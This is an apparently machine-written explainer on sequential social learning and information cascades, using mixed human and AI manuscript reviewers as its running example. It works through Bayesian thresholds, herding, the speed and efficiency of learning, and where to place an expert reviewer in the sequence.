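# Social learning by agents with mismatched beliefs and unequal noise

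## Learning from earlier decisions: the basic model

Social learning means forming beliefs by watching what others do. In the simplest models, agents decide one after another between two options, one of which is right. Each agent has some private evidence and can see what earlier agents chose, but not their evidence. Economists have studied such sequences since the early 1990s, largely to explain why groups of sensible people so often settle on the same choice, and why that choice is sometimes wrong. The early models mostly gave every agent the same starting beliefs and equally good evidence. Real groups rarely fit these assumptions, and groups that mix people with AI systems probably fit them even less.

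Suppose a manuscript passes through a series of reviewers, some human and some AI. Each one reads it, sees the earlier verdicts, and then accepts or rejects it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives nearly the same example, in which a referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper should lean towards rejection, and should lean further after learning of two rejections.

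Humans and AI already review some of the same papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and people could read their arguments in full. The basic model covers a harder case, in which later reviewers see only the verdicts of earlier ones.

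### From evidence to a decision

Let the state H be 1 if the manuscript is sound and 0 if it is not. The true prior p0 is the actual probability that H = 0 before anyone has read the manuscript. Agent n starts from an assumed prior q_n for the same event, which may differ from p0. Its private signal is evidence that only it sees. The model assumes that signals are independent given the state, so one reviewer's misreading does not make another's more likely.

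Bayes' rule is easiest to use in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of one state divided by that of the other. On this scale independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log odds of state 1 = log((1 − q_n) / q_n) + evidence in the earlier decisions + evidence in agent n's own signal

Each piece of evidence is a log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability in state 1 to its probability in state 0. The first two terms together give the public belief, which is the probability of a state given the earlier decisions alone. We write b_n for the public belief in state 0 at agent n's turn. Agents with different priors each compute their own b_n.

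A reviewer's decision depends on both their belief and how much harm each possible error would do. Let c10 be the loss from accepting an unsound manuscript and c01 the loss from rejecting a sound one. Accepting has the lower expected loss when the odds of state 1 (the manuscript is sound) exceed c10/c01. If accepting a bad paper does three times the harm of rejecting a good one, a reviewer should accept only when soundness is more than 75% likely.

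Now suppose that the signal Y_n equals H plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_n², the agent's noise level. The evidence in the signal is then (Y_n − 1/2)/σ_n², and the whole calculation reduces to comparing one number with a threshold. In *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018) derive it. Agent n accepts when

Y_n > 1/2 + σ_n² log( c10 b_n / (c01 (1 − b_n)) )

With equal costs and an even public belief, the threshold is 1/2, midway between the average signals of the two states. A change in the public belief moves an agent's threshold more when the agent's own signal is noisier. For example, if the public belief in state 0 rises to 70%, an agent with noise level 1 needs a signal above 1.35 before it accepts, while an agent with noise level 0.25 needs one above 0.71.

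### What a decision leaves out

A signal can take any value but a verdict only two, so later reviewers cannot distinguish between signals that lead to the same verdict. Suppose the first reviewer has noise level 1, an even prior and equal costs. A signal of 0.4 favors state 0 by odds of only about 1.1 to 1, while a signal of −1 favors it by about 4.5 to 1, yet both lead to rejection. Later reviewers must therefore judge the rejection by how often a first reviewer rejects each kind of manuscript. The rate is 69% for unsound manuscripts and 31% for sound ones, so the rejection favors state 0 by about 2.2 to 1.

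The loss grows once agents start to follow one another. After the first rejection, the second reviewer's threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.31. A second rejection then adds evidence of only about 1.5 to 1 for state 0, because a mediocre signal would have produced it in either state. An acceptance would be much stronger evidence, about 4 to 1 for state 1, which is enough to outweigh the earlier rejection. Seo and colleagues make the same point about longer histories. In a model with Gaussian noise, a sixth agent who sees four decisions for 0 and then one for 1 should take the last decision seriously, since only strong evidence would have justified departing from the earlier four.

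### How two matching decisions can settle the matter

Two 1992 papers showed how large this loss can be. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with 100 people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A is better with probability 51%, and each person has one private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels the first person's signal for A, which leaves only the prior, so the second person also goes to A. Because the second person would have chosen A with either signal, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. All 100 end up in A, although their pooled signals make it practically certain that B is better.

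Banerjee's formal model is more complicated, with a continuum of options, one of which has a payoff. The binary model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch is easier to calculate with. Suppose both states are equally likely, the two errors are equally bad, and each agent receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. One signal then gives odds of 7 to 3 in favor of the state it indicates. An indifferent agent follows its own signal, which is Banerjee's convention.

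The first reviewer follows its signal. If it accepts, the public odds for soundness become 7 to 3. A negative signal would bring the second reviewer's odds back to even, so it follows its own signal too. Both verdicts therefore reveal the reviewers' signals. If both accept, the public odds rise to 49 to 9. A third reviewer with a negative signal then has odds of 7 to 3 for soundness and accepts. It would also accept with a positive signal, so its verdict reveals nothing about its signal, and the fourth reviewer faces the same public odds as the third.

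If the first two verdicts disagree, they cancel and the process starts over. An agent ignores its own signal when the public likelihood ratio is stronger than a single private signal, a condition that *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) states as a lemma. A lead of one verdict is only as strong as one signal, so agents start ignoring their signals once one verdict leads by two.

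Taking reviewers in pairs gives the chance of a wrong outcome. Both signals in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They differ with the remaining probability of 0.42, and the next pair then starts from scratch. The process stops at the first matching pair, after 3.4 reviewers on average, and locks in the wrong verdict with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%.

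That is better than the 30% error rate of a reviewer working alone, but poor given what the group knows collectively. The following figures give the chance that a reviewer at a given place in the line decides wrongly, first when it sees earlier verdicts and then when it sees earlier signals.

| Place in line | Sees earlier verdicts | Sees earlier signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
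| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 16.6% | 12.6% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |

An endless line of reviewers who watch one another does slightly better than five who pool their evidence, and worse than seven. Each reviewer reasons correctly and picks the verdict most likely to be right, but this withholds a signal that later reviewers could have used. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality, and notes that people who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone's choice. In the 70% model, if the first twenty reviewers decide without seeing one another's verdicts, their verdicts reveal their signals, and the twenty-first errs only 2.6% of the time. But each of those twenty errs 30% of the time, so whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on whose verdict counts.

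The 15.5% depends on the rule for ties. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, indifferent agents toss a coin. A second reviewer whose signal contradicts the first verdict therefore copies that verdict half the time, so two matching verdicts sometimes rest on a single signal. With 70% accuracy, their formula gives a 24.7% chance of settling on the wrong verdict.

The order of the signals also matters. If two positive signals arrive before two negative ones, every reviewer accepts, but if the negative ones arrive first, every reviewer rejects.

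On the other hand, the agreement is easily upset because it rests on so little evidence. One published signal against the majority, as accurate as any single reviewer's, makes the next reviewer's own reading count again, however many have already gone along. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the effect of such disclosures when signals are 75% accurate. Without disclosures, the group settles on the right choice 81% of the time. With an average of ten disclosures per 1,000 agents, the figure reaches 98% by the 1,000th agent.

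### Herds, cascades and learning

A herd exists when all agents make the same decision from some point on. An information cascade exists when agents make the same decision regardless of their private signals, so others learn nothing new from their decisions. In the binary model, herds and cascades occur together, which is one reason people often confuse them.

When signals are richer, herds can form without cascades. With Gaussian noise, a sufficiently extreme signal can outweigh any history of decisions, so no agent ever ignores its own signal completely and no cascade starts. Agents still end up making the same decision. Smith and Sørensen (1996) write in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must." *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, also describes an intermediate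 case, the limit cascade, in which each decision still depends slightly on the agent's signal, but the dependence fades so fast that the group can settle on the wrong answer.

The distinction affects how much weight to give a row of identical verdicts. Ten independent acceptances from reviewers who are right 70% of the time would be evidence of about 4,800 to 1. If each reviewer saw the earlier verdicts, as in the binary model, the evidence is only 49 to 9, or a little over 5 to 1, because the last eight verdicts add no information. An editor who does not know whether the reviewers saw one another's verdicts cannot tell which figure applies.

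Asymptotic learning requires that, with probability one, only finitely many agents decide wrongly. This is much stronger than requiring that a single sequence end in correct decisions. In the 70% model, about 84.5% of sequences end with everyone choosing correctly, but asymptotic learning fails because in the other 15.5% the errors never stop. Smith and Sørensen showed that wrong herds are possible only when there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be.

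For a panel of fixed size the long run hardly matters, and a more useful yardstick is the Bayes risk of the last decision. This is the expected cost of the last agent's errors, computed with the true prior:

R_N = c10 p0 P(agent N chooses 1 | H = 0) + c01 (1 − p0) P(agent N chooses 0 | H = 1)

In the 70% model, with both costs set to 1, the Bayes risk is the error rate in the table. An arrangement of agents can have a low Bayes risk without achieving asymptotic learning, and a process that does achieve it may still have a high risk for a panel of five.

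### Three ways for agents to be mismatched

The model so far assumes that agents share one correct prior, have equally good signals and know this about one another. Each of these assumptions can fail on its own.

Agents can differ in their assumed priors. Two reviewers with noise level 1 and equal costs read the same manuscript and both receive a signal of 0.9. The one who starts from q = 0.3 has a threshold of −0.35 and accepts, while the one who starts from q = 0.7 has a threshold of 1.35 and rejects. Rhim and Goyal (2012) motivate *Social Teaching* with research on juries in which defendants who wore glasses received fewer guilty verdicts. They suggest that jurors, who cannot know the true prior probability of guilt, estimate it from how the defendant looks. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the second person would have gone to B with only a slightly different prior, putting A's chances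 at 49% instead of 51%.

Agents can also differ in their noise levels. A specialist and a newcomer do not read a manuscript equally well, and an AI reviewer may be better than both at some parts of reviewing and worse at others. In the AAAI-26 survey, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. These opinions about usefulness do not measure noise levels, but they do suggest that equal noise is a poor default assumption.

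The remaining mismatch is in what agents believe about one another. To use an earlier verdict as evidence, an agent needs to know the threshold and the noise behind it, but it usually has to guess. An agent is misspecified if its model of the world or of other agents is wrong and it does not revise that model. Rhim and Goyal study agents who do not know one another's priors and interpret every earlier verdict as if their own prior had produced it. Seo and colleagues extend this to noise levels. Both papers show that, as a result, the first agent's actual prior has no effect on how the second agent interprets a given verdict, but it does change how often each verdict occurs, and so how often the second agent is wrong.

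## When agents with correct beliefs end up right

A line of reviewers can settle on the wrong verdict even without any of these mismatches, as it sometimes does in the 70% model. In the 2000 version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen showed that with two states, asymptotic learning holds exactly when private signals are unbounded, meaning that they can be arbitrarily strong evidence for either state.

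### Bounded and unbounded signals

In the 70% model, signals are bounded because none gives odds better than 7 to 3. Gaussian signals are unbounded, meaning the odds they give can be arbitrarily high. This distinction has little to do with how good a typical signal is. A reviewer with noise level 100 working alone judges correctly only 52% of the time, yet a long enough line of such reviewers ends up right with probability one. Reviewers whose signals are right 99% of the time, and always give odds of 99 to 1, can still settle permanently on the wrong answer.

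Agents with correct beliefs can still herd on the wrong choice if the strength of their signals is limited. Suppose the prior is even, the two errors cost the same, and the strongest possible signal gives odds of K to 1. Agents stop responding to their signals once the public odds exceed K, and one decision is never stronger evidence than the strongest signal, so the public odds never exceed K². Since a correct Bayesian belief is wrong as often as its odds imply, a herd is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + K²). This minimum is about 0.01% for reviewers whose signals are 99% accurate. For reviewers whose signals are 70% accurate, it is 9/58, or 15.5%, which is exactly their error rate when indifferent agents follow their own signals.

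There is also a limit to how badly a herd can do. *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2018) proves that a herd of rational agents is right at least as often as an agent who has only the strongest possible signal, which means at least 70% of the time in the 70% model. The proof covers agents who act one at a time, and also those who act in groups, talk to their neighbors or revise their decisions, as long as nearly all of them end up agreeing. With unbounded signals the guarantee rises to 100%, so Smith and Sørensen's result holds in these settings too.

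### Why the public belief settles on the truth

The proof follows the public odds of the false state. Let the manuscript be sound (H = 1), so that these odds are b_n/(1 − b_n). After each verdict, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of that verdict's probability in state 0 to its probability in state 1. The expected new odds, given that the manuscript is sound, are therefore

P(accept | 1) × odds × P(accept | 0)/P(accept | 1) + P(reject | 1) × odds × P(reject | 0)/P(reject | 1)

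The probabilities for state 1 cancel, and those for state 0 sum to one, so the expected next odds equal the current odds. A quantity for which this always holds is called a martingale. With noise level 1 and an even prior, for example, the first reviewer of a sound manuscript rejects it 31% of the time, raising the odds of state 0 from 1 to 2.24, and accepts it 69% of the time, lowering them to 0.45, so the average is still 1.

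A martingale that never falls below zero converges to a finite value with probability one, so the odds of the false state cannot grow without limit. This rules out the worst outcome, in which agents become ever more certain of the false state.

The odds can settle only at a value that the next verdict would leave unchanged. If the next reviewer would accept on some signals and reject on others, each verdict is more likely in one state than in the other, so either would move the odds. The odds can therefore settle only where no signal changes the decision. With bounded signals, there are many such values, including some at which reviewers give the wrong verdict. With unbounded signals, a strong enough signal outweighs any positive finite odds, so the only value left is zero, where the public belief assigns probability one to the truth.

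Smith and Sørensen use their overturning principle to show that the decisions settle too. Suppose a reviewer rejects after a long run of acceptances. The next reviewer knows that the dissenter saw the same run, also had a private signal, and still judged rejection to be better. Anyone relying on the public record alone should now reject, so a single dissent moves the public belief to the dissenter's side, however long the run was. If dissents went on forever, the public belief would keep crossing the decision threshold and could not converge. Since it converges to the truth, only finitely many agents decide wrongly.

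In the Gaussian model, one rejection can outweigh ten acceptances. With noise level 1, an even prior and equal costs, ten acceptances in a row give public odds of about 8.2 to 1 that the manuscript is sound. A rejection by the eleventh reviewer is about 12 times as likely if the manuscript is unsound as if it is sound, so it shifts the odds to about 1.4 to 1 against soundness. This result relies heavily on shared knowledge that the reviewers are rational. If later reviewers suspected that the dissenter was careless, the rejection would count for less.

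The theorem holds for any prior that gives both states some probability, but *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more states, the same signals can lead to correct learning from some priors and wrong herds from others. Navin Kartik and co-authors showed in 2024 that agents learn from every prior if, for any two options, signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence for the states in which either one is better. Chen's condition is that signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence against each option. When it fails, wrong herds occur for at least some priors.

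### How slowly decisions add up

The theorem does not establish how long agents take to end up right. In the Gaussian example, the first ten reviewers all accept an unsound manuscript with probability 6.6%, and after such a run the eleventh reviewer still accepts it 95% of the time.

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, worked out the pace. When agents see earlier signals, the log odds of the true state grow in proportion to n, by 1/(2σ²) per signal on average in the Gaussian case. When agents see only decisions, the log odds approach

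(√2/σ) × √(log n)

To double them, the number of agents has to rise to its fourth power. For noise level 1 the two rates compare as follows.

| Number of earlier agents | Log odds from decisions (limiting formula) | Average log odds from signals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 500,000 |

A million verdicts are thus worth about as much as eleven readings that everyone can see.

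Each decision adds less information as agreement becomes more predictable. Once the public belief strongly favors acceptance, another acceptance raises the log odds only by about the probability that the reviewer would have rejected an unsound manuscript. For Gaussian signals, that probability falls roughly like exp(−σ²x²/2) as the log odds x rise, so the log odds grow like √(log n) after n acceptances.

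The speed of learning depends on the signal distribution. If the chance of a strong enough contrary signal falls like exp(−x), the log odds grow like log n, and if it falls like 1/x^k, they grow like n^(1/(k+1)). Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that some distributions bring the growth arbitrarily close to proportional to n, though never quite proportional. Learning from decisions is therefore always slower in the long run than learning from signals, but the huge gap in the table is for Gaussian noise.

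Gaussian noise also makes the expected time until the last mistake infinite, even though that time is finite with probability one. For any ε above zero, the chance that the first mistake comes at agent n is at least a constant times 1/n^(1+ε). The last mistake can't come before the first, so its expected time is at least the sum over all n of n times this chance, which is infinite when ε is at most 1.

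The delay comes from waiting for a run to break. For any signal distribution, the probability that the line switches between verdicts at least m times falls exponentially in m, so long histories usually consist of a few very long runs. When strong signals are common enough, as in the 1/x^k case, runs are short and the expected time to the last mistake is finite. This result refuted Sørensen's conjecture that this expected time is always infinite.

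### Counting the wrong decisions

The date of the last mistake is a strict measure, since a single error by the millionth agent counts as much as a million errors in a row. Efficient learning instead requires the expected number of wrong decisions to be finite. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found a necessary and sufficient condition on the signals for this.

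Imagine that an agent starts from an even prior and looks only at its own signal. Let r be the probability it then assigns to state 1, and let F(x) be the chance that r is at most x, averaged over the two states. Near zero, F describes how often agents receive very strong evidence for state 0. If the signals treat the two states symmetrically, it also describes how often they receive equally strong evidence for state 1. Learning is efficient if and only if

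∫₀¹ dx / F(x) < ∞

Only values near zero matter, because that is where F can be small enough to make the integral infinite.

The integral comes from the expected length of a wrong run. Suppose the manuscript is unsound, every reviewer so far has accepted it, and the public belief in state 0 has fallen to a small value u. The next reviewer rejects only if r is below u, which happens with probability of about 2F(u). If the reviewer accepts, u shrinks by about that same fraction, so it takes about du/(2uF(u)) reviewers for u to fall by a small amount du. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a wrong run lasts long enough to reach u is roughly proportional to u. Multiplying this chance by the number of reviewers gives a term proportional to du/F(u), and adding up these terms gives the expected length of the run.

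If F(x) behaves like x^α near zero, the integral is finite when α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The borderline case, α = 1, includes signals for which r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Reviewers with such signals are right 75% of the time on their own, not very different from the 69% for Gaussian reviewers with noise level 1, but they get strong signals far more often. When a manuscript is unsound, about one in 500 of the uniform reviewers gets evidence of 999 to 1 or better against it, compared with fewer than one in ten billion of the Gaussian reviewers. For Gaussian signals, F falls faster than any power of x near zero, so learning is inefficient at every noise level.

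Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in the *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"*, calculate that in the uniform case the chance of the first n agents all being wrong is close to 1/(πn). The sum of these chances is the expected length of the opening wrong run. It is infinite, so learning is inefficient in this sense. But the sum grows only like the logarithm of n, and their exact formula implies that a line of a million agents opens with a wrong run of about 4.5 agents on average. This average stays small for any group that could exist. Thinner tails make the run longer, and with α = 2 its expected length, cut off at n agents, grows like the square root of n.

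The criterion can also rank signals in an order that few editors would choose. A Gaussian reviewer with noise level 0.01 who judges alone is wrong about three times in ten million, yet the expected number of errors in an endless line of such reviewers is infinite. Other reviewers might find conclusive proof one way or the other 1% of the time and otherwise learn nothing, so that alone they are right barely more than half the time. In a line, everyone copies the first guess until someone finds proof against it, after which everyone is right, so the expected number of errors is at most 99. An editor with a panel of five should still prefer the Gaussian reviewers, because rare, decisive evidence helps only when the line is long enough for someone to find it.

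Agents can do better with Gaussian signals when the state affects the signals' variance instead of their mean. Suppose signals have mean zero in both states but a higher variance in state 0. An extreme signal is then strong evidence for state 0, while the evidence any signal can give for state 1 is limited. Rosenberg and Vieille show that the integral is finite exactly when the variance in state 0 is more than twice that in state 1. Agents then escape a wrong opening run after a finite expected wait if state 0 is true, but a wrong herd can last forever if state 1 is true.

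### Changing what agents see or gain

Long runs make verdicts uninformative, but Rosenberg and Vieille found that showing reviewers only the latest verdict leaves the condition for efficiency unchanged. In the uniform case, the chance x_n that agent n is wrong follows x_(n+1) = x_n − x_n². The error rates begin at 25%, 18.8% and 15.2% and eventually behave like 1/n, so their sum is again infinite. Showing each agent one randomly chosen earlier decision does worse, and under a mild condition on the tails it never gives efficient learning.

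They left open whether a cleverer disclosure rule could succeed. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, prove that no disclosure rule can when F behaves like x^α with α ≥ 1. Their planner, who could be the journal's editor, sees every verdict and chooses what to reveal to each reviewer. The planner may also offer a bonus for one of the two verdicts. Even then, learning stays inefficient unless the total of the bonuses offered is infinite. Gaussian signals do not have tails of this kind, so the theorem does not cover them.

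The proof relies on a conflict between getting today's verdict right and learning from it. A well-informed reviewer rarely errs but mostly repeats what the planner already knows, while a poorly informed one reveals more but errs more often. Brandl and colleagues show that, without large bonuses, the expected movement in the planner's log odds at each step is at most a constant times the chance of error. If the expected number of errors were finite, the total expected movement would be too. The log odds would then settle at a finite value, leaving a lasting chance of error at every step, so the number of errors would be infinite, which contradicts the assumption.

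A planner who could set reviewers' thresholds, instead of letting each reviewer use the one that serves them best, could achieve efficient learning for all of these signals with the same two verdicts. The two-valued verdicts alone therefore don't prevent efficient learning. The obstacle is Banerjee's herd externality, which arises because reviewers gain nothing from informing those who come later.

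A planner can offer reviewers a bonus for dissenting from the majority. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to a reviewer, a bonus of 0.9 leads the reviewer to dissent unless at least 95% sure that the majority is right. As the public belief becomes more extreme, the bonus has to approach 1 to have any effect, and the planner has to keep offering it to infinitely many reviewers. Brandl and colleagues prove that, when reviewers see the full history, a planner can achieve efficient learning while keeping the expected payout below any chosen amount, because the bonus applies only when the public belief is extreme and reviewers then seldom dissent. The planner must still be able to pay every bonus offered, which may be harder than the small expected cost suggests.

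Hiding decisions can still reduce errors, even when it cannot make the expected number of errors finite. In an example from the same paper, each agent has a tiny chance of a conclusive signal and otherwise gets one that is right two-thirds of the time. The first decision might rest on a conclusive signal, so it is slightly more credible than the second agent's ordinary signal. Everyone therefore copies the first agent until a conclusive signal contradicts the herd, which starts out wrong about a third of the time. If the planner hides the first decision from the second agent, the third agent sees two independent decisions and combines them with its own signal. The chance that the herd starts out wrong then falls to about 7/27, or 26%.

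## Agents whose noise levels differ and are known

Suppose some reviewers judge manuscripts better than others, and everyone knows how good each reviewer is. Beliefs stay correct because a Bayesian agent gives more weight to a better reviewer's verdict. But the quality of a reviewer's signal also determines whether their verdict adds any new information, so the order in which strong and weak reviewers give their verdicts now matters.

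### Which agents still use their own signals

Take binary signals, equal costs and an even prior, and let agent n's signal be right with probability a_n. A signal for state 1 multiplies the odds of state 1 by a_n/(1 − a_n). It can therefore overcome a public belief b_n in state 0 only if a_n/(1 − a_n) is at least b_n/(1 − b_n), which means b_n ≤ a_n. Likewise, a signal for state 0 can prevail only if b_n ≥ 1 − a_n. If indifferent agents follow their own signals, agent n does so exactly when

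1 − a_n ≤ b_n ≤ a_n

Outside this range, the agent follows the public belief. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) derives the range and the agent's chance of error, which is the smallest of b_n, 1 − b_n and 1 − a_n.

More accurate agents follow their own signals over a wider range of public beliefs, so the same history can lead a weak agent to ignore its signal while a strong one still acts on its own. After two acceptances in the 70% model, the public belief in soundness is about 84.5%. A third ordinary reviewer then accepts regardless of their signal, but a specialist who is right 90% of the time would still reject on a negative one. A cascade among ordinary reviewers therefore ends if a good enough reviewer turns up, which is one reason Bikhchandani and colleagues write only that a cascade blocks learning "at least for a time".

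With Gaussian signals there is no sharp cut-off, but the same tendency remains. Suppose the public odds are 4 to 1 that a manuscript is sound. An acceptance by a reviewer with noise level 0.25 multiplies these odds by about 2.5, and a rejection divides them by about 14. For a reviewer with noise level 1, the corresponding factors are about 1.2 and 6. The noisier reviewer relies more on the earlier verdicts, so its own verdict adds less information.

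### Where to put an expert

Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and everyone else 70%. If the expert goes first, the public belief in its verdict is 90%, which is outside the 30% to 70% range where the others would follow their own signals. They all copy the expert, so each of them is right 90% of the time, however long the line gets.

If the expert goes second, the long-run accuracy is still 90%. The expert's odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the first verdict's 7 to 3. Even when the two disagree, the public belief that the expert is right is 79%, so the third reviewer copies the expert's verdict.

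The expert does more good in third place. The first reviewer follows its own signal, and so does the second, who is at worst indifferent between doing that and copying the first. Both signals therefore become public. The expert then always follows its own signal, because the public belief never goes beyond 84.5%.

| First two signals | Expert's signal | Probability | Chance that the line ends up right |
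|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 0.441 | 1 |
| Both right | Wrong | 0.049 | 0.620 |
| One of each | Right | 0.378 | 1 |
| One of each | Wrong | 0.042 | 0 |
| Both wrong | Right | 0.081 | 0.886 |
| Both wrong | Wrong | 0.009 | 0 |

In four of these, the expert's verdict takes the public belief outside the range in which the others use their own signals, so everyone after the expert copies. In the fifth case, the first two are right and the expert is wrong. The odds of the true state are then 49/9 divided by 9, or 49 to 81, a belief of about 38%, so the fourth reviewer uses its own signal. If that signal is wrong, the belief in the truth falls to 21% and everyone after copies the mistake. If it is right, the belief rises to 59% and the fifth reviewer also uses its own signal. A right signal from the fifth reviewer leads everyone after to copy the correct verdict, and a wrong one returns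 the odds to 49 to 81. The chance x of ending up right therefore satisfies x = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3x), which gives 0.620. The case in which the first two are wrong and the expert is right is the mirror image, with x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7x, or 0.886.

Weighting each chance by its probability gives a long-run accuracy of about 92.1%. The expert is no more accurate than before, but later reviewers are more accurate because they can now combine the expert's verdict with two others that did not depend on it.

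Putting the expert third raises the error rate of each of the first two reviewers from 10% to 30%. It lowers each later reviewer's error rate by at most about 2 percentage points, so it reduces the expected total number of errors only if the line has at least 23 reviewers. In a shorter line where every verdict counts equally, the expert should go first.

Late in the line is the best place for a strong expert, but not for a slightly weaker one. The following figures give long-run accuracy when everyone else is right 70% of the time.

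| Expert's place | Expert right 90% of the time | Expert right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 83.7% |

A line with no expert is right 84.5% of the time in the long run, and putting an 80% expert in first, third or fifth place lowers that accuracy. In third place, the expert copies the first two reviewers if they agree, because their shared verdict is right 84.5% of the time and the expert's own signal only 80%. If they disagree, the expert's verdict starts a cascade that is right only 80% of the time, whereas ordinary reviewers starting again from even odds would have reached 84.5%. The expert works better in second place. If it contradicts the first reviewer there, the public odds favor it by only 12 to 7, so the third reviewer's signal can still change the decision.

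Arghal and colleagues study a planner who buys accuracy for each agent in turn, as an editor might pay for more careful reading. The planner cares about every agent's errors, but less about later ones. When the public belief b_n is extreme, the planner buys nothing. When it is close to 1/2, the planner buys a perfect signal if the price is low enough. In between, there can be a range where the planner buys an accuracy equal to the larger of b_n and 1 − b_n, which is the lowest at which the agent still uses its signal. The agent then errs as often as it would by copying, so only later agents benefit.

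### Better signals and worse herds

Making one reviewer more accurate can also harm the group. Suppose every reviewer after the first has a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first reviewer's signal is right 69% of the time, the second uses its own signal, and the group's long-run accuracy is about 80.4%. If the first reviewer's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone copies the first reviewer, and long-run accuracy is 71%. The change raises the second reviewer's accuracy by one percentage point but lowers the accuracy of everyone after it.

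Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Signal Accuracy and Informational Cascades*, found jumps of this kind even among identical agents. In their model, signals can be more accurate in one state than in the other. For example, a reviewer might recognize 70% of sound manuscripts but a different share of unsound ones. Raising the two accuracies always makes wrong cascades rarer when they are equal, as in the standard model, but not always when they differ.

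The main example concerns an investment that is good with probability 25%. Passing up a good investment costs three times as much as taking a bad one, so an agent with no further evidence is indifferent. The signal is right 70% of the time when the investment is good. As its accuracy for bad investments rises past 70%, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps from 18% to 30%. Raising both accuracies together can also make this chance jump, in another case from 23% to 28%.

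The error rate jumps at 70% because the stronger signal switches from negative to positive there. At equal accuracies, one positive and one negative signal cancel. Just below 70%, the negative signal is slightly stronger, so a first rejection is enough to start a cascade. Just above 70%, the positive signal is slightly stronger, so a first acceptance is enough. This makes wrong rejections rarer and wrong acceptances more common. Total errors rise because three quarters of the investments are bad.

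These results come from simulations with ten million runs for each point, and Pastine and Pastine offer no theorem on how common such jumps are. The simulations also count errors without weighting them by their cost. Just below 70%, agents end up taking about 12% of bad investments and passing up about 38% of good ones. Just above it, the two percentages are reversed. The expected loss is the same on both sides of the jump because bad investments are three times as common as good ones, but each mistake about them costs a third as much.

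That fits a theorem in *Value of Information in Social Learning* by Sato and Shimizu (2026). They rank signals by Blackwell's criterion, under which one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. With binary signals, two options and no ties, giving everyone a more informative signal never lowers any agent's expected payoff. The theorem requires all agents to have the same signal quality, both before and after the improvement, so it does not rule out the harm from improving only the first reviewer's signal.

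With three possible signals, the guarantee fails even for identical agents. The following numbers illustrate Sato and Shimizu's counterexample. Suppose half of all manuscripts are sound, and accepting an unsound one does three times the harm of rejecting a sound one. A reviewer finds proof that a manuscript is sound, finds proof that it is unsound, or remains unsure. When the manuscript is unsound, the reviewer remains unsure 10% of the time with either the old reviewing method or a new one. When it is sound, the reviewer remains unsure 50% of the time with the old method and 20% with the new one, so the new method is better by Blackwell's criterion.

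With the old method, an unsure reviewer thinks the manuscript is sound with probability 83%, above the 75% needed to accept it, and so accepts. Reviewers then reject only when they have proof, so a single rejection shows everyone that the manuscript is unsound. With the new method, an unsure reviewer puts the probability at only 67% and rejects, so a rejection is no longer proof. If rejecting a sound manuscript counts as a loss of 1, the new method lowers the first reviewer's expected loss from 0.15 to 0.10 but raises the second's from 0.015 to 0.020, and every later reviewer is worse off as well.

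In both versions the losses approach zero as the line grows, because either state can produce a signal that proves it. Such signals are unbounded, and Sato and Shimizu show that unbounded signals do at least as well in the limit as any others, for every decision problem. Bounded signals, however accurate, can't have that guarantee against any informative alternative.

### Speaking order when reputation is at stake

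In capital cases, the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, gave their opinions first so that they would not defer to their seniors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) mention this rule in *Information aggregation in debate* and ask whether it is a good one when everyone knows how accurate each expert's signal is.

Unlike the reviewers above, its experts care only about looking well informed once the truth comes out, not about the decision. A separate decision maker hears all the reports and then chooses. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong public belief will suspect that the signal is wrong and report what everyone expects to hear. Reports therefore stop conveying information once the public belief is too extreme for the next expert to contradict, much as in an ordinary cascade but with a different motive.

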